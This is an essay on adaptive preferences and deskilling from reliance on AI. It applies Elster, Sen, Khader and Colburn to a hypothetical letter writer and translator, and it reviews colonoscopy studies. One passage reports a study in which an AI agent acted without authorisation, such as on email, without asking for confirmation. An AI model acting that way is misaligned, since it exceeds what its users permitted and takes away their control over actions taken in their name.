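# Adaptive preferences and reliance on AI that leaves no regret

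## The question and the ideas it rests on

An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or changes in response to limited options, typically without intending or noticing it. Philosophers and economists developed the idea for cases of poverty and oppression, in which people come to want little because few options are open to them. Everyday use of AI raises a milder-looking version of the same problem. For example, a woman used to write her own difficult letters (condolences, complaints, an apology to her brother), but for the past three years an AI has written all of them. She could no longer write such a letter alone, and she does not mind. The question is whether her use of the AI has harmed her, and how much the fact that she does not mind should count towards the answer.

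### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox as his model for what he called adaptive preferences. He was criticizing the version of utilitarianism that ranks social arrangements by how much welfare they produce and measures welfare by how far people get what they want. On this view, shutting the fox out of the vineyard causes no loss, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was already sure that he would get none. Elster argues that the fox's preference can hardly justify the exclusion when the exclusion produced the preference.

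This objection concerns how a preference formed, and it leaves open whether the rejected option was any good. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns points out in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Elster's idea describes a process and does not refer to an objective notion of well-being. In her summary, people unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, which relieves the pain of wanting it.

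People give up hopeless wants all the time and are often wiser for it. La Fontaine ends his retelling of the fable, which Elster printed at the head of his chapter, by asking whether the fox's response was not better than complaining. In another of Elster's epigraphs, S.-C. Kolm suggests that calling the grapes too green would be good Buddhism if the fox had reached his calm by seeing through his desire, but he reached it by deceiving himself about the grapes. Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, starts from a wider definition, which covers any preference that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, especially when they scale their desires back to what is probable or at least possible. He notes that few writers dismiss such preferences altogether.

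The economist Amartya Sen used the idea of adaptive preferences to argue against measuring welfare by satisfaction. In *The Standard of Living*, lectures he gave at Cambridge in March 1985, he describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen grants that happiness is worth having but denies that it is the only thing worth having, so this person's happiness cannot show that they are doing well. Desire is little better as a measure, because people whom society has beaten down adjust their desires to what they can get, and a missing desire may reflect "only an absence of hope". Sen still accepts desires as evidence, in some contexts, of what a person values. Measuring welfare by choice confuses choosing something with benefiting from it. Sen also distinguishes valuing something from being content, since a person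 can still value something they lack and have learnt to be happy without.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) applies the point to politics. She defends a list of central human capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, and accepts that many women, past and present, have not wanted some of them. She argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. This exposes her to the charge of paternalism (interfering with people's choices for their own good, without their agreement). She answers it in part by saying that policy should aim to make people able to do or be these things, and leave each person to choose whether to use that ability.

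How often preferences adapt in this way is less settled than the philosophers' examples suggest. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. She also cites David Clark, who judged that evidence from development studies gives only limited support to the adaptation argument.

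The letter writer's case is harder than the fox's because the fox never had the grapes, while she could once write letters alone and gradually gave that up for an AI that worked. The AI first enlarged her option set (the things she can in fact do, given her circumstances and abilities) by adding a quick way to get a letter. Writing one alone dropped out of the set only later, through disuse. She probably never felt the frustration that drives Elster's process, since she kept getting her letters, so if her preferences adapted at all, they did so in Breakey's wider sense. She may have no adaptive preference under Serene Khader's stricter definition, which Robeyns reports. Khader requires that the preference conflict with the person's basic flourishing, that it arise in conditions that do not favour such flourishing, and that the person would not have formed it in better conditions.

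Sen could also point to poverty and illness as signs, independent of anyone's feelings, that his contented person was badly off. But the only thing the letter writer might be deprived of is the missing ability, and people who disagree about her case disagree about whether that ability was worth keeping.

### Reliance, deskilling, regret and harm

Reliance means regularly having an AI do all or part of what one would otherwise do oneself. The term is neutral, since a person can rely on an AI and lose nothing. Deskilling means losing an ability through disuse. A student who has never written a difficult letter, because an AI always did it, has failed to acquire the ability rather than lost it. Unaided ability, or how well the person performs the task without the AI, is what matters in both cases.

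Some people notice deskilling, or think they do. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive AI dependence, participants described abilities declining. Bystanders said dependent users were losing social skills and the confidence to solve problems or manage emotions on their own. Dependent users also doubted whether they could succeed without a chatbot. These are impressions rather than test scores, but they count against any claim that nobody feels such a loss.

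Regret means judging that one would have done better to choose otherwise, usually with some pain at the thought. It concerns a past choice, so it differs from wanting a lost ability back today. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) contains a clear instance of regret about AI. Twenty participants used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks and generally rated its output a success, with mean scores of at least 4.30 on four tasks and 3.70 on the one that involved email. They still expressed regret or discomfort that the agent had acted without authorisation, and all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. People can therefore regret how an AI acted even when its output is good. But these users had a specific event to regret, and a session with the agent had not weakened the standard they judged it by ("ask me first"). When an ability fades over three years,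 there is no such event, and the standard may fade too.

On the comparative sense of harm used here, a practice harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. This is hard to judge, partly because it requires a comparison with a life that did not happen. The letter writer may be better off than she was three years ago and still worse off than if she had kept writing. Theories of well-being also disagree about whether losing an ability makes people worse off if nobody misses it.

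### From no regret to no harm

Someone who sees nothing wrong in the letter writer's case can offer a short argument:

1. If reliance on AI had harmed people, they would regret it.
2. They do not regret it.
3. So it has not harmed them.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. The second premise is a factual claim and, going by the young adults' accounts, is probably false of some users. If we grant it for people like the letter writer who really are content, whether the argument is sound for them depends on the first premise.

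A similar inference runs through much technical work on AI. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, examine the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and report that its dominant practice takes preferences as an adequate representation of those values. Researchers often infer the preferences from choices. In a common model the probability that a person makes choice $c$ is

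$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where $U(c)$ is the utility of the choice to that person and $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better option. Under this model, each letter that the woman hands to the AI is further evidence that she values delegating. She would produce the same run of choices if she had simply become unable to do anything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object, among other things, that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences change.

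The first premise is reasonable in ordinary cases. Suppose a man sells his house for too little and learns the next year that it has resold for more. He regrets the sale because it didn't affect his understanding of money, which he uses to judge the loss.

For the letter writer, the ability and the standard for judging its loss may not be separate. Writing hard letters herself gave her practice both in finding the right words and in telling them from merely smooth ones. Once the AI writes the letters, she practices neither skill. If both fade, she judges the AI's letters by what she can still see, which is that they are fluent, they go out on time, and her brother replies. By that standard she has lost nothing, and she would say so whether the loss was trivial or serious. So the first premise fails wherever the process that removes the ability also removes the standard by which the person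 would judge its loss.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday and work tasks people want AI to take over, concludes that these decisions involve the value of doing an activity oneself as well as the benefits and risks of automation. It also cites earlier work in which AI help changed people's sense of ownership and accomplishment even while it improved their performance. Judging AI help only by its results would miss a loss of ownership or accomplishment. People might also stop noticing such a loss over time, but that is hard to determine from their preferences alone. In the study, people who had already used AI for a task tended to want more of it automated, which could mean that their preferences had adapted or that they were satisfied with a good tool.

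Economists have a formal version of the difficulty. Sen quotes A. C. Pigou's method for deciding whether someone's position has improved between two periods, which is to ask whether they want what they gained more than what they gave up, assuming their tastes haven't changed. If three years ago the woman preferred a life in which she writes her own letters, and today she prefers one in which she no longer can, her tastes have changed. Pigou's question then has one answer under her earlier tastes and another under her current ones, and her lack of regret reflects only the current ones.

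Her lack of regret is strong evidence that reliance hasn't harmed her only if harmed people usually feel regret, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that, before hearing from her, an observer puts the chance of harm at 30%, and that 5% of unharmed people regret their reliance. If 90% of harmed people feel regret, learning that she feels none lowers the chance of harm to about 4%. If the standard has usually been lost along with the ability, so that only 10% of harmed people feel regret, the chance falls only to about 29%.

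It also does not move it upwards. Refuting the first premise takes away a reason for thinking her unharmed and supplies no reason for thinking her harmed. A critic who treats her calm as a symptom makes the opposite mistake, because people whom reliance has left better off are calm too. Donald Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), argues that many preferences which other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and he would sort the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. (That test is harder to apply if the capacity to appraise is part of what has faded.)

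Robeyns repeats Khader's warning about three errors that observers make. They mistake an outside constraint for a fact about someone's psychology, misread a trade-off the person has made between goods, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. Misreading a trade-off is the obvious risk with the letter writer. She may have knowingly traded a skill she used six times a year for evenings with her children.

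### Why regret may not arise

There are at least four reasons why she might feel no regret, and each fits a different version of her story.

She may not have noticed the loss, because the AI is always available and she never has to write without it. In that case her contentment is not a judgement about the loss, and an afternoon of trying to write a letter by herself might change it.

She may also know that she has lost the ability and no longer value it. Much then depends on how she stopped valuing it. Losing the ability to write letters may have led her to decide that they do not matter, much as the fox in the fable dismissed the grapes he could not reach. Or she may have changed her mind for good reasons, as people do at forty about the ambitions they had at twenty. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) uses the term "preference inversion" for a state in which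 a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided, and discounts or denies the loss.

A third version of her has worked out that going back is now the worse option. Relearning would take months of clumsy letters, and the people she writes to have come to expect quick, polished ones. If a friend asks whether she would return to writing her own, she says no, and she is right. But she may still have been wrong to stop, just as a person can be right to stay in a town they were wrong to move to. Her friend won't find that out by asking only whether she would go back.

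Finally, she may really be better off. Perhaps the letters are kinder than hers were, she spends the time on things she cares about more, and she would still think so if her old ability returned tomorrow. In that case she has nothing to regret, and the short argument's conclusion is true of her even though the argument did not establish it.

In all four versions, the woman tells a visitor that she does not mind. Only the last version rules out harm, and in the other three she may or may not have been harmed. The versions can also overlap, since someone may notice only half of a loss and stop caring about that half. The rest of the discussion is about how to tell them apart.

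## Telling a change in values from a loss of ability

Suppose the letter writer says she has stopped caring about writing her own letters. She would say the same thing whether she had stopped for good reasons or bad ones. There is also nothing wrong with what she wants, since plenty of sensible people have never cared to write their own letters. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026) presents this as the general puzzle about adaptive preferences. If a preference is genuine and its content is untroubling, any fault must lie in its history. But outside influence alone can't be the fault, because every preference is subject to it.

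Jon Elster, Serene Khader and Ben Colburn have each proposed a way of telling suspect preferences from ordinary ones. They mostly had in mind people whose options were closed off by someone or something else. Nobody stops the letter writer from writing, but her own choices, one letter at a time, have made writing well less of an option for her.

### Elster: does the preference reverse?

In *Sour grapes*, Elster worried about wants that come from "a process that preempts the choice". He compared that process with other ways preferences change, and Philippe Mongin (1991), a philosopher of economics, reviews the resulting classification. A change may bring what a person wants closer to what they can get, as with the fox and the grapes, or push the two apart, as with people who always want what they don't have. It may also be reversible or irreversible. Habit and learning are both irreversible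 in Elster's scheme, and they look alike from outside. For example, a farmer who once worked in the city and goes back to the countryside out of nostalgia may be addicted to country life, or he may have tried both and learned which he prefers.

Sour grapes differ from habit and learning because the change in preference reverses quickly once the option returns. Breakey suggests that this happens because the person never stops wanting the thing, even as they get used to dwelling on its defects and work up some scorn for it. When the lover or the promotion becomes available after all, they drop the scorn and admit they wanted it. One way to test the fox in the fable is to hand him a ladder. If he climbs up and eats, his low opinion of the grapes depended on his not being able to reach them. A fox who had learned from years of eating grapes that they disagree with him would leave the ladder alone.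 This test needs no theory of what is good for foxes, and it relies on what the fox does, which is harder to fake than what he says.

Elster's test gives a clear answer when a lost option can be restored without changing the person, which makes it hard to apply to the letter writer. She has lost the option of writing well, and she can recover it only through practice. Taking the AI away for an afternoon would only let her write badly. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* accepts the long-established finding that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learnt it, so recovering hers might take weeks rather than years. But practice can also change what she wants. If she enjoys writing again after two months of it, an observer can't tell whether an old desire has resurfaced or the training has given her a new one. If she still prefers the AI, that could be because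 she has learnt that she is better off with it or because using it has become a habit.

Elster also proposed a sign that someone's wants have *not* shrunk to fit their circumstances. As Mongin reports it, we can presume that a person's wants are autonomous when they can think of something better than the best thing they can have. A letter writer who says "I'd rather still be able to do these myself, but the AI's will do" has kept a want that she can't satisfy, so her wants probably haven't just followed her options. The absence of this sign doesn't show that someone has adapted, because a person who thinks that what they have is best may be right.

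Mongin doubts that people can always make the comparison this requires. In one of Elster's examples, people before and after the Industrial Revolution evaluate the old society, the industrial one that replaced it, and a fairer industrial society that never existed. People before the change would need a premonition of industrial society to do this. The letter writer is better placed, since she has lived both with and without the AI. But she has to recall and judge what it was like to write well, and the abilities she needs for this may have faded.

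Elster makes an exception for people who change their wants on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists do when they train themselves to want what they can have. He calls this character planning. Adaptive preferences, he says, usually involve devaluing the option that is out of reach, often more than the situation calls for, whereas a planner tends to think better of the options that remain. So if the letter writer says that people who write their own condolences are showing off, that is a worse sign than if she says how much she likes her free evenings. It is only a hint, though. Mongin points out that ordinary utility theory can't express the difference, because it has no absolute zero. The gap between writing and using the AI's letters widens by the same amount whether the value of writing falls by five points or the value of the AI's letters rises by five.

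The letter writer neither planned her character nor did what Ulysses did. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the sirens. He deliberately changed his options and left his preferences as they were. Mongin describes mixed cases, in which someone deliberately narrows their options and their preferences then adapt unintentionally. Elster's example is marriage. This is the nearest thing in his scheme to relying on an AI, because the person's own choices narrow their options. But someone who marries knows that they are closing off other options, and Ulysses wanted to be tied up, whereas the letter writer only wanted a letter. She chose to delegate each one, but it doesn't follow that she ever chose to lose the ability.

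### Khader: does it conflict with flourishing?

Khader developed her definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) for development workers, who have to decide when to question what poor women say they want. It differs from Elster's approach mainly by requiring that the preference conflict with the person's basic flourishing. She doesn't need to know whether the change was conscious or whether frustration drove it.

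Khader's definition has the advantage of not treating most adaptation as a problem. Breakey repeats Nussbaum's example of children who wish they could fly, then grow up and accept that they can't. They have adapted to a limited set of options and are better off for it. The definition doesn't count this as a problem, because a person can flourish without flying. It does count it as a problem when a woman has come to think that she deserves less food than her husband, even if she says so calmly.

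Most reliance on AI would not meet the flourishing requirement. People have flourished without being able to write a good letter, translate Portuguese or find their way across a city without a map. Reliance comes closer to meeting the requirement when someone delegates something that many other parts of life depend on, such as working out what they think or keeping up a friendship. An isolated man who now talks only to a chatbot, and says he prefers it, might well have an adaptive preference in Khader's sense.

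Khader also asks whether the person would have formed the preference in better conditions, a question that is useful in less serious cases too. Suppose the letter writer started using the AI while she was working two jobs. If she would have kept writing had her hours been shorter, her preference partly reflects a lack of time. A retired neighbour who made the same choice may simply not like writing. Elster's test would have trouble separating the two women, since both have lost the ability and would need months of practice to recover it. But even the preference of the woman with two jobs doesn't conflict with basic flourishing, so it isn't adaptive by Khader's definition.

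That may be the right result for Khader's purposes, since a definition that let development workers question every lowered ambition would do a lot of harm. But it also makes the definition a poor guide to whether someone has lost anything, because a person can lose an ability that mattered a lot to them without falling below any plausible minimum for a human life. If the lost ability does seem central to a good life, anyone applying the definition has to defend a view of what basic flourishing includes.

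### Colburn: does it depend on being hidden?

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy but thinks Elster never explains why. The lack of an explanation becomes clear when Elster tries to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning, since in both cases people change what they want because of what they can get. Colburn finds three possible distinctions in Elster's text and rejects each.

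- One is that adaptation is a purely causal process while planning is deliberate. But deliberate planning has causes too.
- Another is that adaptation is unconscious. Yet people get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody concludes that their wish for dinner is suspect.
- The last is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas a planner is guided by preferences about which preferences to have. Against this Colburn uses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband has a strong wish not to wash the dishes and a strong higher-order wish not to have such disobedient wishes. The higher-order wish may itself be her adaptation to a society with few openings for independent women.

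Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for themselves, a person must be disposed to endorse their values if they reflect on them, and nothing may interfere with that reflection in a way that makes the decision less their own. He argues that *covert* influence interferes in this way. An influence is covert if it would stop explaining a person's preference once they knew about it.

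He illustrates this with an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people want some at the interval. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If someone tells them about the frames, they may find that they have other reasons for wanting ice cream, or they may disown the craving. Either way, they no longer sincerely hold a preference that only the frames explain. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason for believing it is that he can't reach them.

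On Colburn's account, the ordinary preferences that people pick up without thinking are not objectionable. Neither is character planning, since the planner knows what she is doing. The account also suggests that an observer could tell the person how their preference came about and see how much of it remains.

On this test, much of the letter writer's preference looks healthy, because she can say, "I let the AI do it because it's quicker and I've lost the knack", and carry on as before. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* describes the loss of ability as silent, because people who delegate experience the convenience and the result but don't notice the loss building up. Failing to notice the loss is not enough to make her preference adaptive in Colburn's sense. The loss must also be one that could explain her preference only while she doesn't notice it. If she merely happens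 not to have noticed it, somebody could point it out without changing what she wants.

Suppose she believes that the AI's letters are as good as hers used to be because she can no longer notice what they lack. She couldn't accept that explanation and stay confident in the belief. Her preference for delegating may therefore be partly overt (it saves time) and partly covert (she believes the letters are just as good). Breakey similarly distinguishes a person who stops wanting something because wanting it is doing them no good from the fox, who comes to believe without evidence that the grapes are bad. So it helps to notice whether she is talking about herself or about the letters. "I don't need to do that any more" is hard to dispute, but "Nobody can tell the difference" is a factual claim that her brother could check.

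Philosophers still dispute whether a covert history makes a preference defective. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replied that Colburn's argument fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. This objection has some merit, since ice cream may be exactly what a hot audience needs, however they came to want it. Colburn concedes that his argument will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently or don't think it important. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) later made the bolder claim that satisfying a preference makes a person's life go well exactly when the preference has no covert explanation. If he is right, getting what she covertly came to want does the letter writer no good in itself, although she might still benefit from the free time.

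### Coming to prefer what one has chosen

People may think less of options they can't have. They may also come to value an option more because they have chosen it, even when the other options are still open to them. A letter writer who could still write her own letters could come to like the AI's more simply because she kept choosing them.

The classic evidence is psychologist Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment. He asked women to rate eight household products, let each of them choose one of two to keep, and then had them rate the products again. On average, the women rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower, especially when they had first rated the two about equally. Brehm explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with each other or with what one has done. A person who has given up something attractive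 feels better if they come to find it less attractive. In her LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns identifies the same discomfort as the source of adaptation in Elster's account, so the two routes may share a mechanism.

For half a century psychologists took the widening gap between ratings of chosen and rejected products as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the gap would widen even if nobody's preferences had changed, because ratings are imprecise and a choice partly reveals what a person already liked. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6.5 for a toaster and 5.5 for a lamp, but she first rates both at 6. Offered one of them, she will usually take the toaster. When she rates them again, her ratings will tend to fall nearer the true values, so the toaster goes up by half a point and the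 lamp goes down by half a point. An experimenter comparing the chosen product with the rejected one will then find a one-point gap, although the woman likes both as much as she did before.

Chen and Risen tested this by having some people give both sets of ratings *before* they chose. The choice could not have affected those ratings, yet the gap still appeared. The original design therefore can't show that choosing changes preferences, or by how much, although it may still change them.

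Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys how preferences change and reports that choices alter preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with, and that learning and inference account for much of the change. For example, a person may see what they picked and conclude that they must like it. The paper also cites brain-imaging studies in which difficult choices led to lasting changes in how the brain represented the value of the options. If choices mostly change weak preferences, the effect should be largest for people who had never thought much about whether they valued doing a task themselves. That is true of many people when it comes to writing letters, but probably not of a retired journalist.

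Repeated choices can also commit people in a cruder way. Kanwal and Tran point to the sunk-cost effect, in which people who have already put money or effort into something keep going when it would be better to stop. A firm that has spent a year fitting its work around an AI has this kind of reason to keep approving of it.

Chen and Risen's criticism also applies to evidence about AI. The people in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* who had used AI for a task and wanted more of it automated may never have liked the task, in which case their use of AI would reflect a preference they already had rather than change it. Comparing users with non-users can't separate these two explanations. Asking people how much they value a task before they have access to the AI, and then giving access to some of them at random, would come closer.

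### Preference inversion

None of the tests above requires checking whether the person can still do the task. Ancuta Margondai and colleagues include that check in their definition of preference inversion, the end state they propose in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. Someone is in this state only if they prefer to keep delegating, fall short of a set standard when unaided, and discount or deny the loss of ability.

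Margondai and colleagues contrast this with rational delegation, in which someone prefers the AI because it does the job better or more cheaply, and either could still do the task or accurately recognises what they have given up. They call such a preference "efficiency, not pathology". An accountant who lets software add up the columns is delegating rationally if they could still do it on paper, or if they know they no longer can and think the exchange was fair.

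Testing whether someone can still do a task is easy once the standard is set, but the result depends a good deal on that standard. The letter writer can still write a grammatical letter of condolence. She may not be able to write one that would comfort a widow, but it isn't clear that she could have done so three years ago.

The person's attitude to the loss is harder to assess. Denial is easy enough to recognise, as when someone insists that they could still do the task and then can't. It is less easy to tell when someone is discounting a loss. A woman might know exactly what she can no longer do and say that it doesn't matter much. If she is right, she has accurately judged what she traded away and is delegating rationally, but if she is wrong, she is discounting the loss. An observer can't tell which without already knowing how much the ability was worth. So for people who know the facts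 about their own abilities, asking whether their preference has inverted is much the same as asking whether they have misjudged the loss.

Preference inversion is also a theoretical proposal that, as Margondai and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet tested. They believe there is a threshold of accumulated delegation, below which people keep most of their unaided ability and beyond which they lose it sharply and find it disproportionately hard to go back. They also specify what would refute this threshold. Researchers would follow matched groups with and without AI, test them regularly without help, and find that ability fell in a straight line as delegation increased. They would have to examine each person's results separately, because a group's average can decline smoothly even when each person's ability drops suddenly, if the drops happen at different times.

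That test is worth running, but it would only show how ability declines. A researcher could find the threshold where Margondai and colleagues expect it and still not know whether people past it deny what they have lost. To find people with inverted preferences, the researcher would have to measure each person's preference, ability and own estimate of that ability together.

### A translator whose tastes never change

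All of these accounts concern faults in a person's preferences or beliefs, but delegating can leave someone worse off even if their tastes never change and they have no mistaken beliefs about the present. A hypothetical example of a translator illustrates this.

The translator's skill, $s$, starts at 1. In an unaided year she does all the translating herself, which is worth $10s$ to her, counting pay, interest and pride in the work. In a delegated year an AI drafts and she corrects, which is worth $4 + 7s$ to her. Each delegated year lowers her skill by 20%, while an unaided year doesn't change it. Her tastes are fixed, meaning that these two formulas stay the same.

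| Year | Skill at the start | Worth if she delegates | Worth if she works unaided | Advantage of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 9.60 | 8.00 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 8.48 | 6.40 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 7.58 | 5.12 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 6.87 | 4.10 | 2.77 |

Every January she compares the coming year with the AI to the coming year without it, and correctly concludes that the year with it will be better. Over the five years she collects 43.5. If she had stayed in practice, she would have collected 10 a year, or 50 in total.

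The loss comes from the effect of each year on the next, which her comparison leaves out. For $n$ delegated years the total is

$$4n + 35\left(1 - 0.8^{n}\right)$$

against $10n$ for staying in practice. After two years delegation is still ahead, by 20.6 to 20. After three it is behind, by 29.1 to 30, and the gap keeps growing, because a delegated year is eventually worth little more than 4. Impatience would hardly excuse the switch. For the five delegated years to come out ahead, she would have to count each year for less than about half as much as the one before it.

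The advantage of delegating also grows as she becomes a worse translator, from 1 point in the first year to nearly 3 in the fifth. Under the model of choice that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, with its reliability parameter set to 1, the chance that she delegates rises from 73% to 94% over the same period, even though her fondness for the AI hasn't changed. A researcher who assumed that her circumstances had stayed the same would wrongly conclude that she was growing fonder of it.

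Whether she should go back to unaided work at the end of the fifth year depends on whether practice restores her skill, and how quickly. Her skill is now 0.33, so an unaided year is worth 3.3. If unaided work only stops the decline, she would get 3.3 every year from then on, whereas delegating will always bring her more than 4 a year. She is then right not to go back, however far ahead she looks. But suppose each unaided year closes half the gap between her current skill and 1. If she goes back, her total is lower than it would be with delegation for the first two years, but higher by the end of the third, at 18.2 against 17.6. She should therefore go back if she has twenty years left to work, but not if she means to retire in two.

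Elster's test would not classify her preference as adaptive. If someone restored her full skill overnight and asked her to choose for the coming year, she would delegate again, by 11 to 10, so her preference doesn't reverse when the option returns. It has no covert explanation either, since she can recite the formulas and still make the same choice each January. Translating unaided isn't part of basic flourishing on any ordinary view. And if she admits that she can't translate as she used to, and that the five years left her 6.5 points worse off overall, her preference hasn't inverted. All these results are correct, because nothing is wrong with her preferences. (The case is harder if her tastes change along with her skill, since the earlier and later formulas may then give different totals.) An observer who wants to know whether she is worse off has to find out how much ability she has lost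 and what it was worth to her, and can't learn either from her contentment with delegating.

The result also depends on how fast skill declines with disuse, which has to be measured. In this example, the switch leaves her worse off over five years only if she loses more than about 8% of her skill each year. At 5% a year, the delegated years would total 51.7, and she would have been right to switch over that period. She would prefer to keep delegating in that case too, by 9.4 to 7.7 in the sixth year, so her not wanting to go back doesn't show that the switch was right.

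## Measuring what people can do without the AI

To find out how fast the translator's skill declines, someone has to take the AI away and see how well she translates.

Comparing her result with how well she does when the AI helps shows how useful the AI is, but not whether she has got worse. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training, who did better at data-science tasks with AI but lost the advantage when they no longer had it. Wiles and colleagues called the AI an "exoskeleton", which adds strength only while it is worn. Losing the advantage doesn't show that the consultants had become less skilled than they were before they used AI, though using it for long enough could have that effect.

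To find out whether the muscles have shrunk, a researcher can compare people's unaided performance with their own unaided performance before they relied on the AI, or with that of similar people who never did. Using both comparisons is better:

$$\text{loss} = (B_{\text{AI}} - A_{\text{AI}}) - (B_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are average unaided scores before and after a period, calculated separately for people who relied on an AI during that period and people who did not. Suppose the AI users' average falls from 80 to 72 while the others' average falls from 80 to 78, perhaps because the second test was a little harder. Then reliance lowered the users' average by 6 points, not 8.

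The same formula gives a loss of 9 points when trainees improve from 60 to 66 with an AI and other trainees improve from 60 to 75 without one. But the trainees who used the AI never had the skill they are missing, so they weren't deskilled, and they can't remember what having it was like. Measuring deskilling requires testing people who were already good at the task.

A low unaided score can also have causes other than low ability. People who are used to having an AI may not try very hard without one, in which case paying them for correct answers should bring the score back up. Or the cases may have changed. A doctor who sees younger patients this year will find less disease, even if she is as skilled as before.

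### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

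Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined records of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced such a system and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association with AI exposure remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The Hospitalist reports that each of these doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had certainly acquired the skill.

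It is less certain that AI caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign centres to AI at random and had no comparison group of centres without it, so the second half of the formula above is missing. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

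Hospital records can't show whether the doctors noticed any change, but the doctors would have had little evidence of one, because a doctor who misses an adenoma doesn't know it was there. If the doctors shared the work equally, each did about 34 unaided colonoscopies in the second period and found adenomas in about eight patients, compared with about ten at the old rate. A difference of two patients in three months would be hard to notice. According to The Hospitalist, even the researchers had expected a smaller effect and had assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected.

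A Norwegian trial with a different design found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, some before the doctors had AI, some while they used it, and some after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

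The less experienced group seems to have kept more than half of what it gained with AI mostly because the mix of doctors changed. The three who had found polyps least often before AI did 299 colonoscopies in the first phase and 56 in the last. If every doctor had gone back to their own rate from before AI, the group's rate would still have been about 36%. After adjusting for which doctor did each colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues put the odds of finding a polyp at 1.03 times what they had been before AI, practically no change. That estimate doesn't adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease (15% compared with 26%). Doctors in the trial found polyps more often in older patients and less often in patients with that disease, so the change in patients could be hiding a small loss.

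Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the months when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided results, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Detection might therefore drop while doctors are used to the AI and recover once they have to work without it.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI. It didn't raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues think the doctors may have been unenthusiastic about it. Doctors who ignore the AI's marks on the screen keep practising detection on their own, so they have no reason to get worse at it.

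The Norwegian trial is also compatible with a fair amount of deskilling. The experienced doctors' odds of detection after AI were an estimated 0.93 times their earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 millimetres or more, so it could have missed a decline in spotting smaller ones.

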